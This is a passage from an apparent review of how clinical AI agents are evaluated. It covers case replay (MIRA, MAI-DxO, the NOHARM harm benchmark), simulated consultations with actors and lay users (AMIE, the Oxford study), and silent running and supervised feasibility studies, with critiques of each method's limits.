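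MIRA, the agent from Dresden and Heidelberg described in the first section, had to gather its own information. It chose from more than 85,000 possible actions, such as laboratory tests, scans, prescriptions and admissions. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that MIRA's average diagnostic accuracy was 87.8%, against 78.1% for a panel of six physicians. pharmaphorum's *AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making* reports that the cases covered eight conditions. MIRA did much better on appendicitis than on pneumonia, so its average would be lower in a hospital where more of the patients had pneumonia. The study also can't show how MIRA would handle the many emergency patients who have none of the eight conditions.

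MAI-DxO approaches the same task by having one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second chooses tests that would distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to low-value tests, and the fifth checks that the orders make sense.

Nori and colleagues describe a case in which these roles helped. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the five roles, OpenAI's o3 model focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons found in the hospital in its first round and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed it, and the investigation cost $795.

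Across all 304 cases, the five roles reduced costs more clearly than they improved accuracy. In the 2025 version of the study, o3 alone was right in 78.6% of cases at an average cost of $7,850. With the five roles, it was right in 81.9% at $4,735, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. When the agent also had to track a budget, it was right in 79.9% at about $2,400. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the five roles.

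These costs are rough estimates. The researchers counted each physician visit as $300 and took test prices from one large US health system's 2023 list. They left out travel, waiting and the risks of invasive tests. They also stopped counting at the diagnosis, even if it was wrong. Physicians spent an average of $2,963 per case and were usually wrong, but a real patient with a wrong diagnosis would come back and need more tests. An accurate agent may therefore save more than the estimate suggests, at least for patients as hard to diagnose as these.

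*Science* published the peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that in this version MAI-DxO reached 83% accuracy on the journal cases and 80% on a separate, newly added set of emergency cases. The emergency cases are more relevant to ordinary hospital use because they were not written up as puzzles. Begeek's *DxO : l'IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) reports that performance depended strongly on the base model and that the agent's design brought only limited gains in emergencies.

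### Harmful advice and missing advice

NOHARM, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues built from the Stanford consultations, grades the actions an agent recommends instead of its diagnoses. A score for diagnosis alone would give full marks to an agent that correctly diagnosed a blood clot but recommended a blood thinner for a patient with a bleeding ulcer.

For each case, eight language models proposed suitable and unsuitable tests, drugs, referrals and advice. After a physician merged the near-duplicates, 4,249 options remained across the 100 cases. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each option, for a total of 12,747 ratings. Their nine-point scale combined whether the benefit of an action outweighs its harm with how severe the harm would be. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends a harmful option and an error of omission if it leaves out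 a necessary one. An error counts as severe only if all three raters agreed that it was.

The benchmark turns the errors in each case into a Safety score:

case safety = 1 − min(*w*ₛ, Σ *w*ₕ*c*ₕ) / *w*ₛ

Here *c*ₕ is the number of errors at severity level *h*, *w*ₕ is the weight of that level, and *w*ₛ is the weight of a severe error. Suppose the weights were 10 for severe, 4 for moderate and 1 for mild. A case with one moderate and one mild error would score 1 − 5/10, or 0.5. A case with one severe error would score 0, as would a case with three severe errors. The score therefore shows how often plans contain serious potential harm, but not how bad the worst plans are.

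Wu and colleagues tested 31 models. The worst made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases and the best in about 9%. A dummy program that only ever recommended reassurance made one in about 29%. Wu and colleagues conclude that doing nothing was potentially more harmful than any of the models. This holds for the share of cases with a severe error, but not for the total number of severe errors. The two models with the highest totals made about 40 each across the 100 cases, while the dummy program made 29.

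Omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors and about half of all harmful errors. Some of this reflects the list of options, since a program that picked options at random also made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission. The models still omitted more than chance would explain, and the best ones did better mainly because they left out necessary tests and follow-up less often.

The researchers measured Restraint, which is high when a model avoids actions that the raters considered uncertain. Safety was highest at middling levels of Restraint. GPT-5 was relatively restrained, and its Safety improved when a prompt made it less so. An agent that developers tune to avoid doubtful recommendations may also leave out necessary ones, and a reviewing doctor can easily miss the omission.

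Scores on general tests only partly predicted Safety. Safety had a correlation of 0.61 with scores on graduate-level science questions and 0.64 with a ranking based on which answers users preferred, so each accounts for about 40% of the variation in Safety between models. Safety had no significant correlation with scores on MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the harm rates are probably out of date, but a hospital still has little reason to infer from exam scores that a model's advice is safe.

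NOHARM also tested whether other models could catch the errors. The best teams of three models scored 8.0 points higher on Safety than the best single models, and teams that combined models from different companies tended to do better. This fits the earlier point that a second model helps when it makes different mistakes from the first.

The benchmark has two limits that matter for agents. Eight language models wrote the list of options, so the benchmark does not penalize omitting a good action that all eight missed. The tested models also received each consultation all at once and could not request more information. NOHARM therefore grades the advice at the end of an episode, and would have to be combined with something like the Gatekeeper to grade the steps that led to it.

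### The comparison with doctors

All four studies report that the system, or the best of several systems, did better than physicians. The physicians worked under very different conditions.

| Study | Doctors | Help available to them | Doctors' result | System's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston emergency cases, at triage | Two internists | The same text as the model | 55% and 50% | 67% |
| MIRA | Six physicians from several specialties | The same eleven tools as the agent | 78.1% | 87.8% |
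| MAI-DxO, journal cases (2026) | Generalists | None; or textbooks and web search | 22%; or 36% | 83% |
| NOHARM, Safety score | Ten internists | Web search and medical references, but no AI | Used as the baseline | Best model 9.7 points higher, weakest 19.2 points lower |

The 2025 version of the MAI-DxO study found the widest gap between AI and physicians, but it also tested physicians under the least natural conditions. The 21 generalists worked through a text chat and could not consult colleagues, search engines or any other source. Nori and colleagues banned searching because the original cases are online. The physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case and got 20% right.

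In the 2026 version, physicians who could use textbooks and the web were 36% accurate, compared with 22% for those without references, 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. References evidently helped, but they closed less than a quarter of the gap with the agent. On the emergency cases, the physicians reached 47% and the agent 80%.

The Korean report also cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or teams, while the study used generalists. A generalist who can't identify a rare cancer can still refer the patient to someone who can. The study shows that MAI-DxO outperforms generalists working alone on difficult cases, but showing that it outperforms a hospital would require a study that lets doctors refer patients.

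The doctors in the Boston study were internists, not emergency physicians, although the patients had come to an emergency department. Brodeur and colleagues also note that emergency decisions are often less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs treatment first, what to do at once and where the patient should go. An emergency doctor who didn't yet know the cause of the breathlessness could still give oxygen and order the scan.

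Selection weakens NOHARM's comparison between models and physicians. The physicians worked on 30 cases, which the researchers chose because the models had done best, worst or about average on them. The 9.7-point lead is also that of the strongest of many models, and picking the top model after seeing the scores tends to exaggerate its lead. A more reliable result is that the average model beat the physicians by 15.6 points on Completeness, the share of cases in which a plan contains every highly appropriate action.

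TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) confirms that the physicians had the same toolkit and possible actions as MIRA, which makes this comparison the fairest in terms of tools. Yet the physicians ordered far fewer blood tests than the hospital had run for these patients. Routine and repeated tests during a hospital stay may explain part of the difference. Physicians may also order differently when they type into an unfamiliar simulator with no patient in front of them, in which case their 78.1% understates what they would achieve at work.

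### Time, outcomes and the patient's own words

Replay can show how an agent reasons from partial information, which tests it orders, and whether it skips steps that experts consider necessary. For an agent that will only suggest diagnoses to a doctor, this is the most relevant evidence available without involving new patients.

A replayed patient does not get worse while the agent works. In SDBench, a biopsy result arrives in the next message. One agent might scan a breathless patient immediately, while another works through a long list of questions, a blood test and an ultrasound before reaching the same diagnosis. Both would get the same mark for accuracy, although a real patient might have collapsed during the second workup. The cost estimate would include the extra tests but not the delay. A test could make results arrive after realistic intervals, but its designer would still have to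 guess how quickly each patient would deteriorate.

A replay also can't show whether anyone would be healthier with the agent. The raters in NOHARM judged potential harm, and no patient received the advice. In Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Adam Rodman, a senior member of the Boston team, says that the model's diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data, but that deploying it would not necessarily improve care. Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO's recommendations with those of doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess, which would at least include patients whose outcomes aren't yet known.

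The patient's side of the conversation is artificial too. The Gatekeeper answers questions about symptoms in clinical language, and MIRA's simulated patient draws on a history recorded by a clinician. In both cases, the agent receives an account that someone has already organized. The real patient might have described her breathlessness as tiredness, or not mentioned her swollen leg because she thought it was unrelated to her lungs.

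## Simulated consultations and experiments with lay users

Standardised patients, the actors medical schools use to examine students, can give the vague or incomplete accounts that case replay leaves out. Google has used them to test a clinical AI agent. A cheaper approach is to give ordinary people a written scenario and let them consult a language model about it. Both methods test the system with real people without putting patients at risk.

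### An examination with actors

The usual format is the objective structured clinical examination. As *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes it, candidates rotate through timed stations, each with a trained actor who portrays one patient. Examiners watch and score the candidate against a detailed checklist.

At a station for the breathless patient, the actor's script might include complaining of tiredness, mentioning a swollen leg only if asked, and worrying aloud about missing work. The checklist might include marks for asking about the legs, ordering a scan and explaining why it can't wait. A candidate who guesses the clot but frightens the patient into leaving would lose marks here, but not on a benchmark that scores only the diagnosis.

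Google adapted this examination for AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research agent that interviews patients by text chat. In a crossover design, the same actor plays each scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with a primary care physician. The order is random because an actor may perform more smoothly the second time. Specialist physicians then rate both consultations without knowing which is which, and the actors rate them too.

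The crossover also makes the comparison more sensitive, because AMIE and the physicians face the same cases. Suppose specialists approve AMIE's plan in 88 of 100 scenarios and the physician's in 74. Then there are 14 more scenarios where they approve only AMIE's plan than where they approve only the physician's. Scenarios where they approve both plans or neither don't affect the comparison.

Blinding works less well than in a drug trial because raters read the replies, and even without a label, a long, tidy reply may reveal that an AI wrote it. Google chose text chat partly because voice or video would have made blinding much harder.

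### AMIE against primary care physicians

The first AMIE study tested history taking and diagnosis. The 2024 preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, used 149 scenarios and, according to the literature review *Human-Computer Interaction*, involved 20 physicians and 20 actors. The 2025 *Nature* version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, has 159 scenarios. In that version, AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the physicians and did better on 30 of the 32 measures that specialists rated and 25 of the 26 that actors rated. However, the physicians were not used to consulting by text chat, while AMIE had practised on simulated conversations of this kind.

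Saab, Stutz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, then tested whether AMIE could manage an illness over three visits. The study used 21 physicians and 21 patient actors, from Canada and India, and 100 scenarios divided evenly among five specialties. Visits were about two days apart, although the scenario might specify a gap of two weeks. At each return visit, the actor reported new symptoms, test results and the response to treatment. AMIE and the physicians could both consult 627 British guideline documents, and both recorded their diagnoses and plan on a form after each visit.

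Saab and colleagues report that AMIE's plans were non-inferior overall, and better in precision and in agreement with guidelines. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, an earlier version of the same study, give detailed figures based on one specialist's rating per case. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026) that *Nature* published, the team later collected three ratings per case, so the final percentages may differ from these:

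| Specialists' judgement of the plan | Visit | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate overall | 1 | 88% | 74% |
| Treatments precise enough | 1 | 94% | 67% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 1 | 89% | 75% |
| Investigations precise enough | 1 | 91% | 91% |
| Investigations precise enough | 3 | 100% | 88% |
| No inappropriate investigations | 2 | 79% | 83% |
| No inappropriate investigations | 3 | 83% | 86% |

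The physicians' small leads in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. AMIE's lead on overall appropriateness faded after the first visit. Specialists and actors separately rated aspects of management such as shared decision making. In a typical comparison, AMIE and the physicians tied in 50% of cases, AMIE won 42% and the physicians won 8%.

AMIE and the physicians differed most in how precise their treatment plans were, meaning whether a plan named the drug, dose and duration. A precise plan is more useful than "prescribe an antibiotic", but precision also depends on how much someone writes, and the physicians typed their forms while AMIE filled in its own automatically. In a clinic, ordering software would often supply the dose.

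The preprint's claim of non-inferiority is weaker than the term implies. Non-inferiority normally means that a new method is worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance, but the preprint's statistical methods include no margin and test only for a difference. With 100 scenarios, such a test can miss a sizeable difference. In a rough calculation that treats the two sets of ratings as independent, AMIE's result on inappropriate investigations at the second visit could be anywhere from 15 points worse than the physicians' to 7 points better.

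*Nature*'s referees also questioned whether the comparison with physicians was fair. One referee, a physician, read two sample scenarios and found that the study doctor in the rheumatoid arthritis scenario jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. Other physicians who saw the example shared the concern. Another referee asked whether doctors from India and Canada would have done better if judged by their own countries' guidelines. Either problem would make AMIE's lead look larger than it is, though two conversations can't show how common poor consultations were. The team eventually agreed to release all 120 scenarios, including 20 used for validation.

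AMIE did less well on a separate test of drug knowledge. With drug labels available, it answered 73.8% of the easier questions correctly and 57.9% of the harder ones, compared with 47.8% for physicians on the harder questions. The test was harder than everyday prescribing because the team deliberately kept questions that a Gemini model could not answer without the label.

The referees also asked how much of the performance came from AMIE's design and how much from its base model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The team reran the examination with programs as patients and graders. One referee pointed out that in this rerun, the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, without any of AMIE's additions, substantially outperformed the version of AMIE tested with actors. By the time the study appeared, a plain model may therefore already have overtaken the system that the physicians were compared with. A developer who swaps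 in the newer model will probably get a better agent, but one that has not been tested in the examination with actors.

Palepu and colleagues did not consider AMIE ready for clinical care. Google has since studied the AI under physician oversight and run a feasibility study with real patients at one Boston hospital, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

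### Members of the public with written scenarios

The specialists in the AMIE studies graded the agent's plan, but a good plan helps a patient at home only if the patient understands and follows it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what people decided after consulting a language model.

The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant worked through one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

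The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the model users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

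The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably exaggerates the loss of accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any of the listed conditions was relevant, which favours long lists. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model given the question directly is likely to list more. The choice of response allowed only one answer, so its gap of at least 12 percentage points is a fairer measure. For Llama 3, even that gap could be due to chance.

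Information was lost both from participants to the models and from the models to participants. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations with participants, well below their rate when given the full text of the scenarios. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of these the user mentioned further symptoms later. One participant with a gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

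More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants then named in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, so they would have done almost as well by picking from the model's suggestions at random.

Two participants consulted GPT-4o about the same case, a bleed around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told the first to seek emergency care and the second to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important clue that a doctor would have asked about.

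The Oxford result only partly applies to agents, because the three models were general chatbots that mostly worked with what users chose to tell them, while AMIE's developers built it to take a history. An agent that asks good questions could recover much of what the participants left out. It would still have to make its conclusion clear to the user, and the AMIE studies did not test whether patients could identify the right advice and follow it.

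The models tested are also two years old. Current models would almost certainly do better on the scenarios when working without users, but Bean and colleagues left open whether users would do better too. The models' lack of medical knowledge was not the main obstacle in 2024, so a model that knows more may not help people much.

### Simulated users as a shortcut

Recruiting more than a thousand people for every new model is slow, so Bean and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could replace them by having it play the user in 300 conversations with the same three models. The simulated users chose the right response in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, much better than the human participants.

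The simulated users' inflated scores also gave little indication of which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher at choosing the response. There was no relationship for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because each is based on only ten scenarios.

The simulated users were also too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one, whereas human participants with the same scenario and model disagreed with one another. A tester who relied on the simulation would therefore miss the patients most likely to get bad advice, those who phrase things badly.

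Exam scores were no better at predicting the results with human users. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on related MedQA questions, but fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

These findings also weaken the evidence from the rerun of the AMIE examination, because its patients were programs too. The rerun's finding that the newer Gemini model is better may still hold, since every version faced the same kind of simulated patient, but it is poor evidence of how well any version would do with people.

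### Users' ratings and safety gaps

Developers often ask users and clinicians to rate an agent's answers, which is easier than measuring what people do with them. Google's personal health agent shows why these ratings need a separate safety check. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) describes the agent's three sub-agents. A data agent analyses readings from devices such as a Fitbit and can work out whether someone is running faster than before. An expert agent interprets the results and answers questions such as whether a blood pressure of 137 over 83 is fine. A third agent acts as a health coach.

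In Google Research's *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, clinicians rated the expert agent's summaries of health data as more relevant and useful than the base model's. Users found the expert agent's answers more personalised and trustworthy.

Diaz (2026), in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, reports that in a *Nature* study the agent outperformed Gemini, its base model, on personal health tasks but had safety gaps in 17% of summaries. This figure does not measure how many users would come to harm. Few users could spot such a gap in a summary of their own health data, and the more they trust the agent, the less likely they are to check.

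### Three stand-ins for a patient

Language-model patients, actors and volunteers all leave out some of what a real patient brings to a consultation.

| | Language-model patient | Trained actor | Volunteer with a written scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fear | None | Performed, if the script calls for it | Little; the volunteer is not ill |
| Unclear complaints | Few; the program restates a written case in plain words | As unclear as the script makes them | Some; volunteers leave things out, but the scenario has already put the symptoms into words |
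| Several problems at once | Only if the case includes them | Only if the script includes them, as many AMIE scripts did | Few in the Oxford study, which built each scenario around one condition |
| Consequences | None | None; the script decides how the illness develops | None; participants received £2.25 each |

Language-model patients are still useful for crude checks, such as whether an updated agent has stopped asking about allergies, because a developer can run thousands of conversations overnight. Actors are suited to comparing an agent with doctors, since both can see the same patient. For an agent that the public will use without a clinician, tests with volunteers provide the most relevant evidence of the three, because they measure the user's decision.

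It's hard to tell which way the lack of fear distorts the results. Participants in the Oxford study tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, with or without a model. Someone with real chest pain might call an ambulance sooner, or might look for reassurance and accept it too readily. Volunteers also know less about their symptoms than patients do. If the scenario doesn't mention whether the pain spreads to the shoulder, a volunteer can only guess at the answer to a model's question about it. The experiment may therefore overstate how much information real users would leave out.

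As in case replay, an agent's mistakes cannot make the patient worse, so the agent looks safer than it is. The AMIE scripts set each patient's response to treatment in advance. If AMIE had chosen the wrong drug at the first visit, the actor would still have returned with the scripted response, although specialists could mark the choice as wrong.

Scripts also keep a consultation on topic. Many of the AMIE scenarios included a second disease or a patient who was not entirely truthful, which is more than most benchmarks include, but the events between visits mostly concerned the main complaint. A real patient who returns after treatment for a clot might talk mostly about her breathing and mention black stools only as she is leaving. Black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding, which would make her blood thinner dangerous.

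## Silent running and first supervised use with patients

Silent running and feasibility studies are the first designs to include patients whose illness is still unfolding. Case replay and simulated consultations leave these patients out.

### How silent running works

Researchers first fix the version of the system, the threshold at which it raises an alarm, and the later finding that will count as the right answer. They then connect the system to the hospital's live data, so it receives each new patient's scans, notes or test results in the same form and at the same moment as a clinician would. Software stores every output with a time stamp and hides it from the clinicians treating the patient, who carry on as usual. Weeks or months later, the researchers look up what happened to each patient and compare it with the stored output.

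During silent running, nobody knows the answer when the system runs, so nobody can select a case or tidy its record with the answer in mind, as they could in a test on old records. The output also can't change the diagnosis or treatment that researchers will use to judge it. The prospective test of Epic's second sepsis model lacked this second protection because the model sent live alerts during the study.

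If a silent system correctly flags a blood clot that the doctors have missed, the patient doesn't benefit, because the output is hidden from the doctors. A team that reads the outputs as they arrive needs a rule for whether to warn the doctors in such cases. If the doctors are warned, that patient no longer counts as a silent case.

In their review of clinical AI after development, El Arab and colleagues treat silent studies as a step between the laboratory and live use, but consider the concept unsettled. Readers of a "silent" study should therefore check whether the data arrived live and whether the output was hidden. The review's evidence from live use is also weighted towards radiology, where a system typically reads one image and gives one answer.

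### A kidney model that worked only on its own files

A case from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children shows what silent running can catch. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys caused by poor urine drainage. Some cases clear up without treatment and others need surgery. To tell them apart, doctors usually repeat an ultrasound every three to six months for several years. Some infants also have a test that requires a radioactive tracer, a needle in a vein and a urinary catheter. The team wanted to predict from the first scans which infants would need surgery, which would spare some children the invasive test and bring others to surgery sooner.

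The model was trained on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients and tested on a random fifth of the set. It had an AUC of 0.90, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%.

From August to December 2020, the team ran the model silently. They fed it the images from each clinic visit and recorded its predictions, which the doctors treating the children did not see. They later collected the decisions about surgery. On 523 scans from 150 new patients, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The model had labelled every kidney as obstructed, which gave it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, and in open use it would have marked every child in the clinic as a likely candidate for surgery.

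Kwong and colleagues considered three possible causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. Obstructed kidneys were more often on the right side (42%, up from 36%). The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment.

The team first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, but the AUC rose only to 0.51. The training images were JPEG files, which discard some detail, while the clinic's new images were PNG files, which keep it. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.84, or 0.85 with age and side included. The abstract lists age, side and file format among the problems corrected, but the file format accounts for nearly all of the recovery.

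This fault appeared only when the model received files straight from the clinic. The original test could not have exposed it, because the test images came from the same set of files as the training images. A doctor reviewing the old cases would not have noticed anything wrong either.

Converting the images did not fully fix the problem, as the model still flagged about 70% of the kidneys that were not obstructed. A model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms if its alarm threshold is badly placed. The team had also used these 523 scans to find the fault, so a good result on them was no longer an independent test.

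They therefore retrained the model on the old and new scans and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans from 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on whether the model used the patient's age and the kidney's side. Sensitivity was at least 97%, but specificity was only 52 to 54%. Because 75 of the scans showed an obstructed kidney, the model would have raised about 73 correct alarms and about 290 false ones.

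The second trial also provides less information about rare groups than its size suggests. The 75 obstructed scans came from 28 patients, and only six of those scans were of girls. Sensitivity was 100% for girls, but six scans are too few to show that the model is safe for them.

Kwong and colleagues also used the silent period to study staff and families. Staff needed less than a minute to get a prediction, and the team learned from a questionnaire that families knew little about how the model would be used in their child's care. The team took this into account when designing the screen that doctors would see.

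### What a hidden agent cannot do

The kidney model needs only images that the clinic would have taken anyway, but an agent chooses what information to seek and has to affect something to get it.

Suppose an agent runs silently beside the doctor who treats the breathless patient from the earlier sections. It can read the nurse's note, but it can't ask the patient whether her leg is swollen, so if nobody else asks, it has to work without the answer. The study therefore measures how well the agent works from someone else's interview. The result may understate the agent's ability, because it would have asked a better question, or overstate it, because the nurse has already turned a rambling account into a clear note.

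Missing results are a problem here too, because nobody carries out a test that only the hidden agent has ordered. Researchers can end the episode when the agent orders such a test. They can also give the agent the results of the doctor's tests and let it continue, but it then continues from the doctor's decisions instead of its own, which hides how one bad decision leads to the next. Inventing the result, as the Gatekeeper does in SDBench, would turn part of the study back into a simulation.

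| The agent's task | What silent running can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Question the patient | Very little | Which questions it would ask, and what the patient would answer |
| Search the record | Nearly everything, including missing data, failed searches and delays | Little, since reading a record changes nothing |
| Order tests | Whether experts consider each order sensible | What the extra tests would have found |
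| Diagnose | Accuracy with the information that staff collected | Accuracy with information the agent collected itself |
| Propose treatment | Whether the plan looks safe on paper | Whether the patient would have done better |
| Escalate | How often it would call a clinician, and for whom | Whether the clinician would respond |

How much silent running can establish depends on the agent's job. An agent that summarises charts or looks for dangerous drug combinations can do nearly all of its work silently. An agent that interviews patients cannot, but researchers can let it hold the conversation openly and keep its recommendation from affecting care.

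### An automated caller after cataract surgery

A study in the Netherlands used this arrangement to test Dora, a telephone system made by the Oxford company Ufonia. Dora calls people who have had cataract surgery, which replaces the clouded lens of the eye. It handles the call without any staff, but has much less freedom than an agent built on a language model. It asks a fixed series of questions about redness, pain, reduced vision, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across the field of view). A classifier matches each answer to an expected meaning, and written rules determine what comes next. At the end, Dora recommends whether a clinician should review the patient. It also recommends a review if it lacks information about a symptom or can't answer a patient's question.

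The protocol for an earlier UK study, *Safety and Acceptability of a Natural Language Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, made sensitivity and specificity primary aims. Wanten, Bauer and colleagues (2025) measured both for a Dutch version of Dora in *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, which included 105 patients at the University Eye Clinic Maastricht between July 2023 and April 2024. Dora called every patient one and four weeks after surgery, in addition to their usual care. Usual care was a telephone call from a clinician after one week (or a hospital visit for patients with one type of lens) and an eye examination after four weeks. The clinicians who made the one-week calls did not know what Dora had concluded.

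The comparison at one week covered 87 patients:

| | Clinician found a concern | Clinician found none |
|---|---|---|
| Dora recommended a review | 1 | 50 |
| Dora recommended no review | 0 | 36 |

Dora's sensitivity was therefore 100% and its specificity 42%. The sensitivity comes from a single patient, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 100%. Wanten and colleagues conclude that Dora is a safe alternative to routine calls by clinicians, but one detected case is very weak evidence of safety. The specificity is much better established and suggests that Dora could have spared clinicians about four calls in ten, provided it doesn't miss the rare patients who need help.

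A clinician also listened to recordings of Dora's calls and judged them independently. By this standard, Dora's sensitivity at one week was again 100% (interval 92% to 100%), and its specificity was 79%. These figures imply that the clinician heard a possible concern in 44 of 100 calls, whereas the ordinary telephone calls led to a change in care for one patient in 87. Most of Dora's false alarms therefore seem to come from a deliberately low threshold for concern rather than from misunderstood answers.

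Dora misunderstood some answers. Two patients said they had floaters, but the system failed to register this and repeated the question. Both then said no, and Dora recorded no floaters. This mistake could not have happened in silent running, because the system would not have been talking to patients.

Dora had raised no concern about four of the 98 patients who turned out, at the four-week examination, to need an unexpected change in care. Three had no symptoms, and doctors found the inflammation in their eyes only with a slit lamp, a microscope for examining the eye. The fourth had double vision from the eye that had not been operated on. A human caller would probably have missed the first three as well, so the result reflects the limits of telephone follow-up more than those of Dora. The safety claim also depends on the reference standard, because Dora missed nobody when compared with another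 phone call but missed four people when compared with an eye examination.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE generates its own questions, so a supervisor can't check a script in advance. After the studies with actors, Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested it with patients who were about to see a doctor. The study, reported in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), ran from April to November 2025 in a primary care practice with about 40,000 patients.

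This version of AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its base model, without extra medical training. During a chat, it keeps a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses, a list of missing information and a draft treatment plan, and it uses these to choose the next question. Before giving an assessment, it restates the problem so that the patient can correct any mistakes. It then presents possible diagnoses as topics to discuss with a doctor.

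The patients had booked an urgent care visit, meaning a prompt appointment for a new complaint. Up to five days beforehand, each of them had a text chat with AMIE from home. One of seven specialists in internal medicine watched the whole chat over a video call with a shared screen, unseen by the patient. The supervisor had to interrupt under any of four conditions:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
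- significant emotional distress related to the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

After the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient, answered questions and corrected any errors. The patient then saw a different clinician, who had received the transcript and a summary with AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

The study began with ten patients and five senior doctors. Recruitment then stopped, as the protocol required, while hospital staff reviewed all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision worked. They made no changes, and recruitment resumed. A pause like this limits the number of people exposed to an unforeseen problem, although ten patients are too few to reveal less common ones.

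AMIE also wrote a full management plan for each patient, but neither the patient nor the clinician saw it. The study therefore combined supervised use, for the conversation and the list of diagnoses, with silent running, for the plan.

Eight weeks after the visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's chart, including later test results and specialists' notes, and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then checked whether AMIE had listed it. In a separate comparison, panels of three doctors rated the diagnoses and plans of AMIE and the clinicians without knowing whose they were. The researchers cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and used Gemini to put all the plans into one format. The raters guessed the source correctly 59% of the time (interval 49% to 69%), so the blinding worked fairly well.

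### Stops, remarks and diagnoses

Of the 114 patients who started a chat, 100 finished it, and 98 of them went on to their appointment. No supervisor stopped a chat under the four criteria. Five patients couldn't finish because the system failed, and another seven dropped out because of problems with their own technology or departures from the protocol.

The supervisors commented to patients three times. In one case, the supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

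AMIE listed up to seven possible diagnoses for each case. The final diagnosis was on the list in 88 of 98 cases (90%), among the first three in 73, and first in 55 (56%). A list that usually contains the answer may be enough for a doctor preparing for a visit. The 56% figure is more relevant to a patient acting alone, who would need to know which diagnosis to believe.

The raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the overall quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans. They rated the clinicians' plans clearly higher only for practicality and cost-effectiveness, so *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) is too broad in concluding that human doctors still write better treatment plans. However, with only 98 cases, the study could have missed a real difference in appropriateness.

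The clinicians could examine the patient and order tests, while AMIE had only the chat, which makes its result more impressive. But the clinicians had also received AMIE's interview and its list of diagnoses, so the study doesn't show how AMIE compares with doctors who work without it.

### Three corrections or six

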